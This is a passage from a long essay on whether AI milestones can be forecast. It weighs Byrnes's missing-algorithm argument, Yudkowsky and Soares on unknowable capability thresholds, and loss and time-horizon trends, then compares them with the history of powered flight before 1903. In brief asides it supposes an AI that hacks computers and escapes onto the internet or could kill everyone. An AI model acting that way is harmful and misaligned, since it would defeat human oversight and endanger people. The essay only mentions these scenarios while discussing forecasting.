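Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the next method to be far better as soon as it arrives. Like Deutsch, he starts from biology. The human brain's learning algorithm has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to encode the rest of the body, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it, which developers make up for with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

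In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the missing algorithm would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but stressed that nobody knows. He thought that once the algorithm was doing anything that looked relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would require perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research, which he expected to be done within two years. He also thought a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it.

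He expects so little warning because a brain-like system would lack the head start that language models get from imitating human text. It would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and it would attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models can't. By then its developers would have done most of the work, and a system that could reach human level could go past it with little more effort. Benchmark scores would not show this progress until very late, because they would be measuring a different kind of AI.

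One commenter thought such an idea might come soon even if language models stall. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let far more people try out ideas at that scale. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's core algorithm without finding it.

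Byrnes's case is weakest on the speed of the transition. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, though his examples of such leaps include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Kwa made a related objection to Ruthenis, who expected a breakthrough in the 2030s to transform the world within a year. Kwa estimated that this would require progress to become about eight times faster, whereas it less than doubled in speed when transformers replaced the previous kind of network. But none of these past changes involved a system with a human's ability to learn, so they may be a poor guide to the speed of this one.

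### What sceptics said was missing

Recent sceptics have been more specific than Deutsch about what is missing. LeCun says that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. Marcus emphasises their failure to form reliable internal models of the world. Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is a favourite of trend forecasters, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate people and do not learn from the results of their own actions. That November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AI models generalise much worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

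Ruthenis predicted in 2025 that each round of further training would only very slightly lengthen the tasks AI agents could do. That looks wrong for software, given how fast the time horizons measured by METR have grown since. Ruthenis also expected agents to fail outside the settings they had trained in. METR has measured much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight, which gives that prediction some support.

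In 2023 Sutskever said that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be unreliability. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything but still made too many mistakes. Driverless taxis have since become common in several American cities. Engineers have gradually made them reliable enough to be useful, at least on city streets, though unusual situations remain a problem.

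Byrnes argued that imitation gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved, to show that a solution might be elegant and still take people a very long time to find. Mathematicians used AI to prove it in November 2026, which counts against such a ceiling, at least in mathematics. One of his commenters had suggested that models might learn to solve problems that people can't, wherever a computer can check the answers.

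Unlike a person, who keeps learning on the job, a language model finishes training before its release. Sutton treats this lack of continual learning as a basic flaw. Companies have mostly worked around this by releasing a new model every few months and by letting models keep notes or consult documents. The discussion on Astral Codex Ten showed that people still disagreed in 2026 about whether these workarounds would be enough.

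People learn from far fewer examples than AI does. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, first studied 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Language models still train on vastly more text than anyone could read. Developers have improved their methods a great deal, but Byrnes argued in July 2026 that those gains come largely from features specific to language models, such as their need for huge amounts of data.

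Sceptics can reply that the solved items never required the missing theory. People have repeatedly assumed that a task, such as chess, required general intelligence and then found that it didn't. Mathematics and programming are also the subjects where computers can check answers most easily, and Ruthenis had predicted that training on such problems would not carry over far to others. This is a reasonable defence of his position because he predicted it in advance. The defence is much weaker when a sceptic drops an item from the list only after AI has mastered it.

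### Recognising a missing theory in advance

One sign of a missing theory is that nobody can calculate what success requires. Bessemer's contemporaries knew how hot a furnace had to be to make steel. The rocket equation let engineers calculate the fuel needed for a trip to the Moon long before anyone could build the rocket. For human-level AI, people have estimates of the brain's computing power but no accepted account of what the brain computes.

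Byrnes suggests a practical check on whether such an account exists. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the human cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks and invents things as people do. So far the theories contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations.

This shows that a theory of the brain is missing, but AI developers may not need one. Nobody had a theory of how grandmasters think when a computer beat the world champion at chess. To show that the gap matters, a sceptic has to name a task that existing methods will keep failing, however much developers spend, until someone has the new idea. Kwa challenged sceptics to build benchmarks of this kind, and observed that people keep trying but AI saturates their benchmarks within a year or so.

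Another participant in that discussion blamed the choice of tasks. Researchers prefer benchmarks that a computer can score, which are also the easiest for AI to train on. The participant suggested having AI play unfamiliar video games against average people, find and complete paid work on freelance websites, or enrol at an online university and try to graduate. Byrnes would set a harder test, in which an AI writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

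## The case that progress is smooth but its milestones are unpredictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that anyone can predict when AI milestones will arrive, but their argument doesn't assume that a theory is missing. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, and they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They accept that an AI metric may follow a straight line for years and that present methods may be enough, but they deny that anyone can say which abilities will appear at which point on the line.

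### Perplexity and chess

The book's online supplement makes this argument in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* Extending a steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well, so a forecaster might correctly predict a future model's perplexity. But nobody knows how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess, so developers have to train it and watch it play. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows, either, what perplexity would correspond to the ability they fear most, the ability to kill everyone.

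The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point at length in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online discussion from November 2021. He invented a conversation with someone who forecasts AI from perplexity. The forecaster repeatedly offers to extrapolate the perplexity trend, but can't say at what perplexity a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability will emerge next, or how much money a slightly better model would earn.

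Yudkowsky also cited Hans Moravec, who forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by around 2010, a speed he then thought might match the brain. The hardware arrived on time, but human-level AI did not come with it. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the Biological Anchors forecast.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a chart of the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on that scale.

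Outsiders could not have based predictions on OpenAI's loss results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase and had not published the results before. People had made predictions from other measures of loss. In 2020, for example, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted GPT-3's benchmark results against loss and extended the fit to future models. But he was predicting scores on existing tests, which is very different from predicting when a model will produce new mathematics.

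The chart also shows that models with similar losses can have very different abilities, a problem that Yudkowsky's remark leaves out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The problem is with loss more than with metrics in general, because METR's time horizons, which measure finished agents, grew rapidly over the same period.

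### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from October 2017, Yudkowsky argued against expecting some event to warn people when AGI is near. People might hope for such a warning if nobody can predict the date from the trend line.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that makes it socially acceptable to react.

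Yudkowsky argues that experts can't warn us when a breakthrough is near, because people close to one often think it is far away. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi each badly misjudged the prospects of an achievement no more than three years before making it. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the wait really was that long. He thinks that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is a few years away or fifty.

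He gives two reasons why this feeling is a poor guide. Researchers judge difficulty by their current tools, but he estimated that one graduate student in machine learning could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. The date of a breakthrough also depends on whoever knows the most, and most experts aren't that person.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI then scored 50 to 60% on these, and the panellist was confident it would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months, a new method reached about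 70%, which was still below that range but probably much closer to it than the panellist had expected.

He also explains why impressive results don't settle the argument. People are unsure how hard each task is, and AI tends to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty they most overestimated. The main thing researchers learned from the computer's 1997 chess victory was that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Anyone can say the next task AI masters was easier than expected too. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed winning at chess, winning at Go and passing the Turing test as signs of imminent AGI, and AI has since done all three without broad agreement that AGI was near.

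The essay is more convincing on whether people will agree about timing than on whether anyone can forecast it. A forecaster could have good reasons for a date and still fail to persuade anyone else. A forecast can also be useful without a warning sign. One reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. Nothing signals that a 1 is coming, but anyone can calculate a 40% chance of success within ten rolls. That calculation requires knowing the odds on each roll, and nobody knows the equivalent odds for AI.

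### Unknown, unknowable and useless

People who make this case sometimes treat three claims as one: that the threshold is unknown, that it is unknowable, and that a forecast from the trend is therefore useless. The threshold is unknown if nobody can currently say what level of the metric will bring the milestone, and unknowable if nobody could find this out before the milestone happens, whatever evidence they had.

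Yudkowsky has good grounds for saying that the important thresholds are unknown, but he thinks they could be known in principle. In the 2021 discussion he wrote that people could have predicted the key events from smooth trends if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets first. On Earth, the nearest substitute is watching rival companies. Once one company's model gains an ability at a certain loss, its competitors have some idea of what to expect when their own models reach that loss. Mowshowitz warns that losses are hard to compare across companies, because their models use different data and split text up differently. The first company to reach a given loss also has no rival's results to learn from.

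Whether a forecast is useful depends on how the probability is spread over possible thresholds. Loss falls as models improve, so at a steady rate:

chance of arrival by time t = chance that the threshold is at or above (present loss − yearly fall × t)

Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The table applies both rates to an invented milestone, with invented probabilities and a starting loss of 0.76.

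| Threshold | Probability | Running total | Arrival at 0.156 a year | Arrival at 0.022 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 10% | 10% | 3 months | 1.8 years |
| 0.68 | 20% | 30% | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| 0.60 | 30% | 60% | 12 months | 7.3 years |
| 0.50 | 20% | 80% | 20 months | 11.8 years |
| No level of loss is enough | 20% | 100% | never | never |

This forecaster doesn't know the threshold, and gives even the most likely value only a 30% chance. The milestone has an 80% chance of arriving within two years at the recent rate of progress, but only a 10% chance at the older rate. The trend is therefore useful even though the threshold is unknown, because someone who needs two years to prepare would want to know which rate applies.

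The forecaster can also update these probabilities as loss falls. If loss reaches 0.68 and the milestone hasn't happened, the forecaster can rule out the top two rows. The probability of a threshold at 0.60 then rises from 30% to 43%, and the probability that no level of loss is enough rises from 20% to 29%.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably ask where the probabilities come from. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that no level of loss is enough will get a very different forecast from the same line. Past abilities provide some guidance, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal improvements in a metric such as loss needn't mean equal gains in ability. When nobody can defend one set of probabilities over another, the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion. Erdil's estimate for finding an algorithm as good as the brain's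 has this weakness because it treats every order of magnitude between two distant limits as equally likely.

The supplement goes too far, however, when it says that extending the line "doesn't help us". *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, by the same authors, makes a looser forecast. It says that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow, and that not knowing when it will come is different from knowing it is far away. That only makes sense if early dates have a substantial probability. It compares this position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. It advises acting without waiting for a date.

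Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Using his chart this way doesn't require a known threshold either.

### Predicting a year ahead

Researchers who work with AI every day can often guess what next year's models will do. In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, offered to predict AI's benchmark scores, the jobs it would do and how much people would pay for it. Christiano said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

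Another participant cited a Google paper on chatbots, which found that the lower a model's perplexity, the more sensible and specific people rated its replies, in an almost linear relationship. Someone else compared perplexity to the density of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted from a graph of density when the iPhone would appear, but anyone who trusted the graph could have foreseen that very cheap transistors would change society.

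Participants also disagreed about what to conclude from a jump. One noted that GPT-3 could earn money when GPT-2 could not, and that predicting this from perplexity would have required knowing how low perplexity had to fall before a model could earn money. Another replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that its revenue usually grows smoothly afterwards. A milestone is a jump by definition, so the jump alone doesn't show that the underlying progress was sudden.

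Yudkowsky's position already allows for some successful short-range forecasts. In his 2017 essay, he says only that timing can "rarely" be predicted with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He replied to Christiano that the changes he cared about, such as the arrival of AGI, are hard to define even after they happen, let alone in advance. In an earlier conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he had asked whether any metric captured the difference people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano preferred to talk about particular applications, and argued that deep learning was becoming an ordinary industry that scaled up more and more predictably.

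Experience is most useful for forecasting when AI can already do part of a task, and less useful when developers make models much larger in a single step. One participant said that GPT-3 went from almost no ability at arithmetic to about halfway up the performance curve in one such step. Du and colleagues (2024) likewise find that some abilities are absent until loss falls low enough, so they don't show up in the scores of weaker models.

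Yudkowsky and Soares also point to superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. But the superforecasters made their estimates three years earlier, in 2022, so their error doesn't show that people can't predict a year ahead.

### What would count against it

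The best evidence against the position would be a record of successful predictions about abilities that AI did not yet have. Before training a model, researchers could list tasks that every existing model fails and write down the loss at which they expect AI to manage each one. They could then compare their predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that new abilities will keep appearing at the same rate. If their predictions were more accurate than the rule across several models and more than one company, it would be hard to maintain that nobody can predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

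Pachocki has made roughly this kind of prediction. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to about 0.68–0.70, which would take five or six months at the recent rate. But he doesn't name the capabilities, so almost any impressive result could count as a success.

Yudkowsky's side has also been reluctant to make testable predictions. When another participant in the 2021 discussion challenged him to name a sudden jump and bet on it, he said only that he was slightly hopeful about a separate thread on theorem proving. It is consistent with his view that milestones are hard to choose in advance, but this also makes the view hard to disprove. He could instead bet that researchers who list milestones in advance will do no better than the simple rule.

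## Could powered flight have been predicted before 1903?

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered aeroplane flights on 17 December 1903. In the ten years before, engineers, scientists and journalists published very different opinions about whether or when this would happen. Comparing their reasoning with the outcome is a fair test of all three positions on AI milestones.

### Chanute's ten problems

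Octave Chanute, a railway engineer, collected the records of almost every earlier attempt to fly. In the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), he divided flight into ten problems, including air resistance, the engine, materials, balance, steering, take-off and landing. He judged how close inventors were to solving each one, and thought none was impossible to solve.

The engine had long seemed the hardest problem. In 1890 the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines weighed 88. Chanute estimated that the flight muscles of birds weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower. But by 1894 Lawrence Hargrave in Australia had built a steam engine weighing 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim in England had built one weighing 8.

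Chanute also calculated how light an engine needed to be. Experiments suggested that one horsepower could hold up about 100 pounds of aeroplane. If the machine and its pilot took up half of that, 50 pounds would be left for the engine and fuel. A machine held up by rotating screws would have only 15 pounds to spare. Since taking off requires extra power, he concluded that flight might be possible with engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, and its engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

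Chanute had a metric and a threshold, and he knew that the best engines had already crossed the threshold. He still gave no date, because he thought the main obstacle was now balance, the cause of almost every failure in practical trials. He expected someone to solve it by practising in gliders and to add an engine later. People would then fly, "perhaps at no very distant day". The Wrights followed that order. Chanute was less accurate about what would come after. He thought aircraft would seldom carry more than ten passengers and would make wars much rarer.

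### Learning to balance

In his August 1893 article *Aeroplanes*, Chanute singled out the German engineer Otto Lilienthal for working on the most difficult problem. Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides from hilltops, some longer than 1,000 feet, and balanced by swinging his body. He died after a crash in 1896. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

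Wilbur Wright told the engineers that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. Maxim's 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in 1894, but nobody could balance or steer it. Once someone solved balance and steering, Wilbur said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

The Wright brothers planned to practise for hours in the steady sea winds at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their gliders had a small movable surface in front to tilt the nose up or down. To tip the machine sideways, the pilot twisted the wings so that one end met the wind at a steeper angle and lifted more. This worked well in 1900, but the glider lifted much less than they had expected, so they got only about two minutes of practice.

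For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area and calculated the lift with the usual formula:

lift = k × wing area × wind speed² × c

Here k converts wind speed into the pressure on a flat plate that faces the wind. Engineers called it the Smeaton coefficient and usually gave it as 0.005. The coefficient c is the fraction of that pressure that a wing turns into lift at a given angle, and Lilienthal's tables gave 0.545 for 3°. With 308 square feet of wing and a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the formula gives 243 pounds of lift, just enough for a glider and pilot weighing 240 pounds. In practice that wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds.

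Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). Biographers usually place the remark on the journey home from Kitty Hawk. A U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission chronology dates the brothers' return to 22 August and Wilbur's lecture to 18 September. In the lecture, he said that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough, and that such an engine was "entirely practicable".

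Wilbur's power estimate in the lecture was much more accurate than his prediction on the journey that flight was fifty years away. With the engine described in the lecture, the 1901 glider would have weighed 340 pounds, or 57 pounds per horsepower, close to the Flyer's figure of about 62. He based the power estimate on measured air resistance, while the fifty-year prediction seems to have come from a disappointing summer.

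### Newcomb's case against flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, published his first sceptical essay, *Is the Airship Coming?*, the same month. He argued that a machine able to carry even one man would require a new metal or a new force. He repeated the argument in a second essay, which he later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates the second essay to 22 October 1903.

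His main argument concerns size:

1. Build two flying machines of the same shape, one twice as large as the other in every dimension.
2. The larger one has eight times the volume, so it weighs eight times as much.
3. It has only four times the wing area.
4. Each square foot of its wings must therefore carry twice the weight.
5. So the smallest machines fly most easily, and beyond some size a machine cannot fly at all.

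Newcomb expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He pointed out that the largest flying birds, such as the condor, weigh much less than a man.

The first four steps are right, but the last leaves out speed. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying 1.41 times as fast. Newcomb knew this, and in the second essay he explains that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second.

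A larger machine has to fly faster to stay up, and flying faster takes more power. If air resistance stays the same fraction of the weight, a machine twice the size needs 1.41 times as much power per pound. The maximum size therefore depends on how much power the engine produces per pound. A sixfold improvement would allow a machine 36 times as large, if its frame could be made strong enough. Engines had improved by about that much since 1890, but Newcomb gave no figures for engines.

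Newcomb's rule also assumes that a designer enlarges a machine without changing its shape. Alexander Graham Bell objected that a designer could get round the rule by, in effect, combining several small machines, and Newcomb accepted this. Chanute found a more practical way round it. His 1896 glider had two wings, one above the other, braced like a truss bridge, and the Wrights adopted the arrangement. Chanute accepted the rule about weight and area, but concluded from it only that inventors should start with the smallest machine that could carry one person.

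Newcomb's other serious objection was that an aeroplane would fall when it slowed down to land. He thought no inventor had shown, even on paper, how to avoid this. But Wilbur had told the Chicago engineers two years earlier that he and Orville landed at more than 20 miles an hour without injury. Newcomb was imagining speeds of several hundred feet per second, while the gliders flew at about 35 feet per second. Neither of his essays mentions gliders, although Lilienthal's 2,000 flights had already shown that wings could carry a man.

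Newcomb also doubted powered flight because he thought people almost never solve a problem that has defeated earlier generations unless they discover something entirely new. He compared flight to squaring the circle and wrote, "We want a great discovery, not a great invention." This is close to the missing-theory position. He was right that inventors lacked some necessary knowledge, but he looked for it in stronger materials and control over gravity.

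In *Twentieth Century Inventions*, a 1901 book of forecasts quoted in the blog post *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011), George Sutherland also dismissed the century's work on aircraft and submarines as misdirected ingenuity.

### Sixty-nine days

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-powered models in 1896. With $50,000 from the War Department, he then built a version large enough to carry a pilot. Its petrol engine weighed about 4 pounds per horsepower, far less than the Wrights' engine. On 7 October 1903 his team launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell straight into the river.

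The pilot, Charles Manly, blamed the launching gear. Many historians think the enlarged frame was too weak, the kind of problem Newcomb's rule predicts when someone simply scales up a model. A second attempt on 8 December also ended in the river. Manly survived both crashes. He had never practised controlling a machine in the air.

Two days after the first attempt, the *New York Times* called the launch a "ridiculous fiasco" in an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The newspaper made fun of Manly for wearing a cork jacket, a precaution Chanute had recommended for experiments over water. It reasoned from how long birds might have taken to evolve wings, and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years.

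Sixty-nine days later, Orville flew for 12 seconds. The longest of that day's four flights lasted 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports that by October 1905 the brothers had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. They didn't fly in public until 1908. According to Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, Orville later said that people had generally thought flight impossible and that "scarcely anyone believed in it" until they saw it.

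### What the Wrights worked out

In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. In his lecture after the season, Wilbur suggested that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, the Smeaton coefficient was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's value for a wing at 3° was nearly 50% too large. These corrections reduce the predicted lift from 243 pounds to 102. Wilbur thought that two wings, one above the other, also lifted slightly less than they would separately, which could account for the rest of the shortfall.

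Measurements made outdoors were hard to trust. In a letter to Octave Chanute on 26 September 1901, Wilbur Wright compared two tests in which the glider, flown as a kite at almost the same angle, had pulled about equally hard. The recorded wind was 7.5 metres per second in one test and 10 in the other, a difference that should have increased the lift by 78%.

That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and tested as many as 200 small model wings in it. Their measuring device compared each wing's lift with the pressure on flat plates in the same stream of air, so errors in the wind speed or the Smeaton coefficient cancelled out. They eventually put the coefficient at about 0.0033. They found that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing shape he had used, so Wilbur had at first blamed him too much. Long, narrow wings worked better than short,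 wide ones, so the brothers gave their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings.

Control took longer to understand than Wilbur suggested in his lecture. In 1901 the glider kept diving or rearing up, and the brothers traced this to the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts. They had expected it to keep moving forward as the wing met the wind at a smaller angle. They flew one wing as a kite, watched which way it pulled, and found that on a curved wing the centre of pressure moves backward instead at small angles. They flattened the wings and were soon making glides of nearly 400 feet.

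Wilbur also told the engineers, wrongly, that gliders could safely do without a tail. When the pilot twists the wings, the side that gains lift also meets more air resistance, so the machine can swing the wrong way. In 1902 the brothers added a fixed vertical tail, then made it movable and linked it to the wing-twisting controls. The pilot could now control all three kinds of rotation: tipping the nose up or down, tilting to either side, and swinging left or right. *The Early History of the Airplane* reports that the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides that autumn.

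Next they needed propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders relied on rules of thumb. The brothers realised that a propeller blade is a wing moving in a spiral, so they could calculate its thrust from their wind-tunnel data. The calculation was difficult because the thrust depends on the angle at which the blade meets the air, but that angle depends partly on how fast the propeller is pushing the air backwards, which depends on the thrust.

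Wright and Wright report that their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. A 12-horsepower engine therefore gave them about 8 useful horsepower. They would have needed a 16-horsepower engine to get as much from propellers like Maxim's.

The Wrights' propeller work produced a new but modest theory. Most of the rest was careful measurement, correcting the numbers in an old formula, and finding and fixing faults one at a time. Mathematicians were developing the modern theory of lift in the same years, but the Wrights did not use it. Flight therefore required several new ideas of moderate size, which the two brothers found in about four years.

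By 1902 the Wrights had learned far more about control than Lilienthal had, but a graph of glide distances would not have shown this progress. Lilienthal had flown more than 1,000 feet in the 1890s, while the Wrights' best glides in 1902 were only a little over 600 feet.

### Did engines set the date?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2021 that flight depended mainly on the power-to-weight ratio of engines. He imagined a debate in the late 1800s. One debater predicts that people will fly within a few years of building engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. The other objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that birds took a very long time to evolve. Kokotajlo compared this to the debate over whether human-level AI will follow soon after developers can train a network the size of a human brain for the equivalent of a lifetime.

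Kokotajlo had a research assistant collect data on historical engines. The graph showed their power-to-weight ratio rising over time, with the first flight coming at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade of its invention. He said that a sceptic in 1895 could have plausibly argued that control would take much longer to solve, but that it turned out not to be hard enough to matter.

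The figures in Chanute's writings, together with those for the two engines of 1903, allow a rough check.

| Engine or muscle | Date | Pounds per horsepower (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest gas engines | 1890 | 88 |
| Lightest steam engines | 1890 | 60 |
| Hargrave's steam engine | by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Maxim's steam engine | by 1894 | 8 |
| Light gas engines | 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| The Wrights' engine | 1903 | about 15 |
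| Langley's engine | 1903 | about 4 |
| Bird muscle in ordinary flight | | 20 |
| Bird muscle while taking off | | 5 to 6 |

A critic in a later online discussion said that Kokotajlo's match was off by an order of magnitude. Chanute's figures suggest a smaller error. By those figures, the Wrights' engine had slightly more power per pound than bird muscle in ordinary flight, and about a third as much as bird muscle during take-off. Even a tenfold error would move the forecast by only about 14 years, because gas engines doubled their power per pound about every four years between 1890 and 1901. Another participant said that forecasting AI with that much precision would be better than any other method they knew.

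The critic also objected that Kokotajlo had found the match after the event. Kokotajlo had written that he guessed it before looking up the data, but the critic replied that this did not make it a prediction. The argument's defender agreed that a prediction made in 1890 would have been far more impressive. Chanute came close to making one in 1894, nine years before the first flight, when he compared engines with bird muscle and decided that engines were probably good enough to make a start.

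The third objection is the most serious. The critic argued that flight required both power and an understanding of how to fly, and that the Wrights beat Maxim, Langley and the French inventor Clément Ader, who had all emphasized engines more. Maxim's engine already had more power per pound in 1894 than the one the Wrights later used. Langley's had nearly four times as much power per pound as theirs, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice.

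Kokotajlo claimed to explain only the decade in which powered flight arrived, and later events partly support him. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris with a 50-horsepower engine and much cruder controls than the Wrights'. Someone would probably have flown before 1910 without the Wrights, although news of their gliders had reached Europe and encouraged experimenters there.

To illustrate how powerful engines can make up for a lack of insight, he described a simple U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. But a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, so the design had a balance problem that Chanute would have recognised. He admitted the mistake, and later wrote that it had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

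The engine trend also depended partly on the effort to fly. Much of the improvement in steam engines between 1890 and 1894 came from people like Hargrave and Maxim, who were trying to build flying machines. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend for marine engines would have missed this improvement.

Kokotajlo called the aeroplane only weak evidence about AI and wanted a study of other inventions that imitate something in nature. One reader suggested nuclear fusion, which imitates the stars and might support the opposite conclusion. Another noted that birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs each evolved flight separately, while only one species has evolved human-level intelligence, so flight may have been an unusually easy case.

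### What a well-informed observer could have forecast in 1900

Someone who had read Chanute and followed the gliding experiments would have known that wings could carry a person, that the best engines were light enough, and that balance was the main unsolved problem. They would also have known that experimenters were making progress on balance and publishing their results. They could reasonably have forecast that powered flight would probably come within 10 or 20 years, with a fair chance that it would come within five.

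As late as September 1901, forecasters could not have narrowed the date of powered flight down to 1903. Even Wilbur Wright had only begun to discover that the standard lift calculation was badly wrong, and nobody yet knew that wing twisting needed a rudder to go with it.

The observer also had no reason to expect gradual, visible progress towards flight. Wright explained why in his lecture. A boat that does 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower still does 4 with one horsepower, so boatbuilders could start small and improve. An aeroplane that flies at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower may need 500 just to stay up, and with less than that it cannot fly at all. Engines can therefore improve for years before powered flight becomes possible.

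Newcomb and the *Times* writer could have made better predictions from published information. Chanute had published his engine figures and his list of problems in 1894. He had checked the problems one by one, while Newcomb relied on a single scaling rule and the newspaper on a comparison with evolution. Wilbur's lecture was in print by December 1901, almost two years before Newcomb wrote that nobody had worked out how to land.

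## How accurate trend forecasts of technology have been

Powered flight is only one famous case. To find out how far forecasters can usually trust a trend, researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes for dozens of technologies. Most of these studies use product cost as the metric, because cost records go back decades and allow comparisons across very different products.

### Two laws of falling cost

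In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer unrelated to the Wright brothers, published a paper on the cost of making aeroplanes. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−w)

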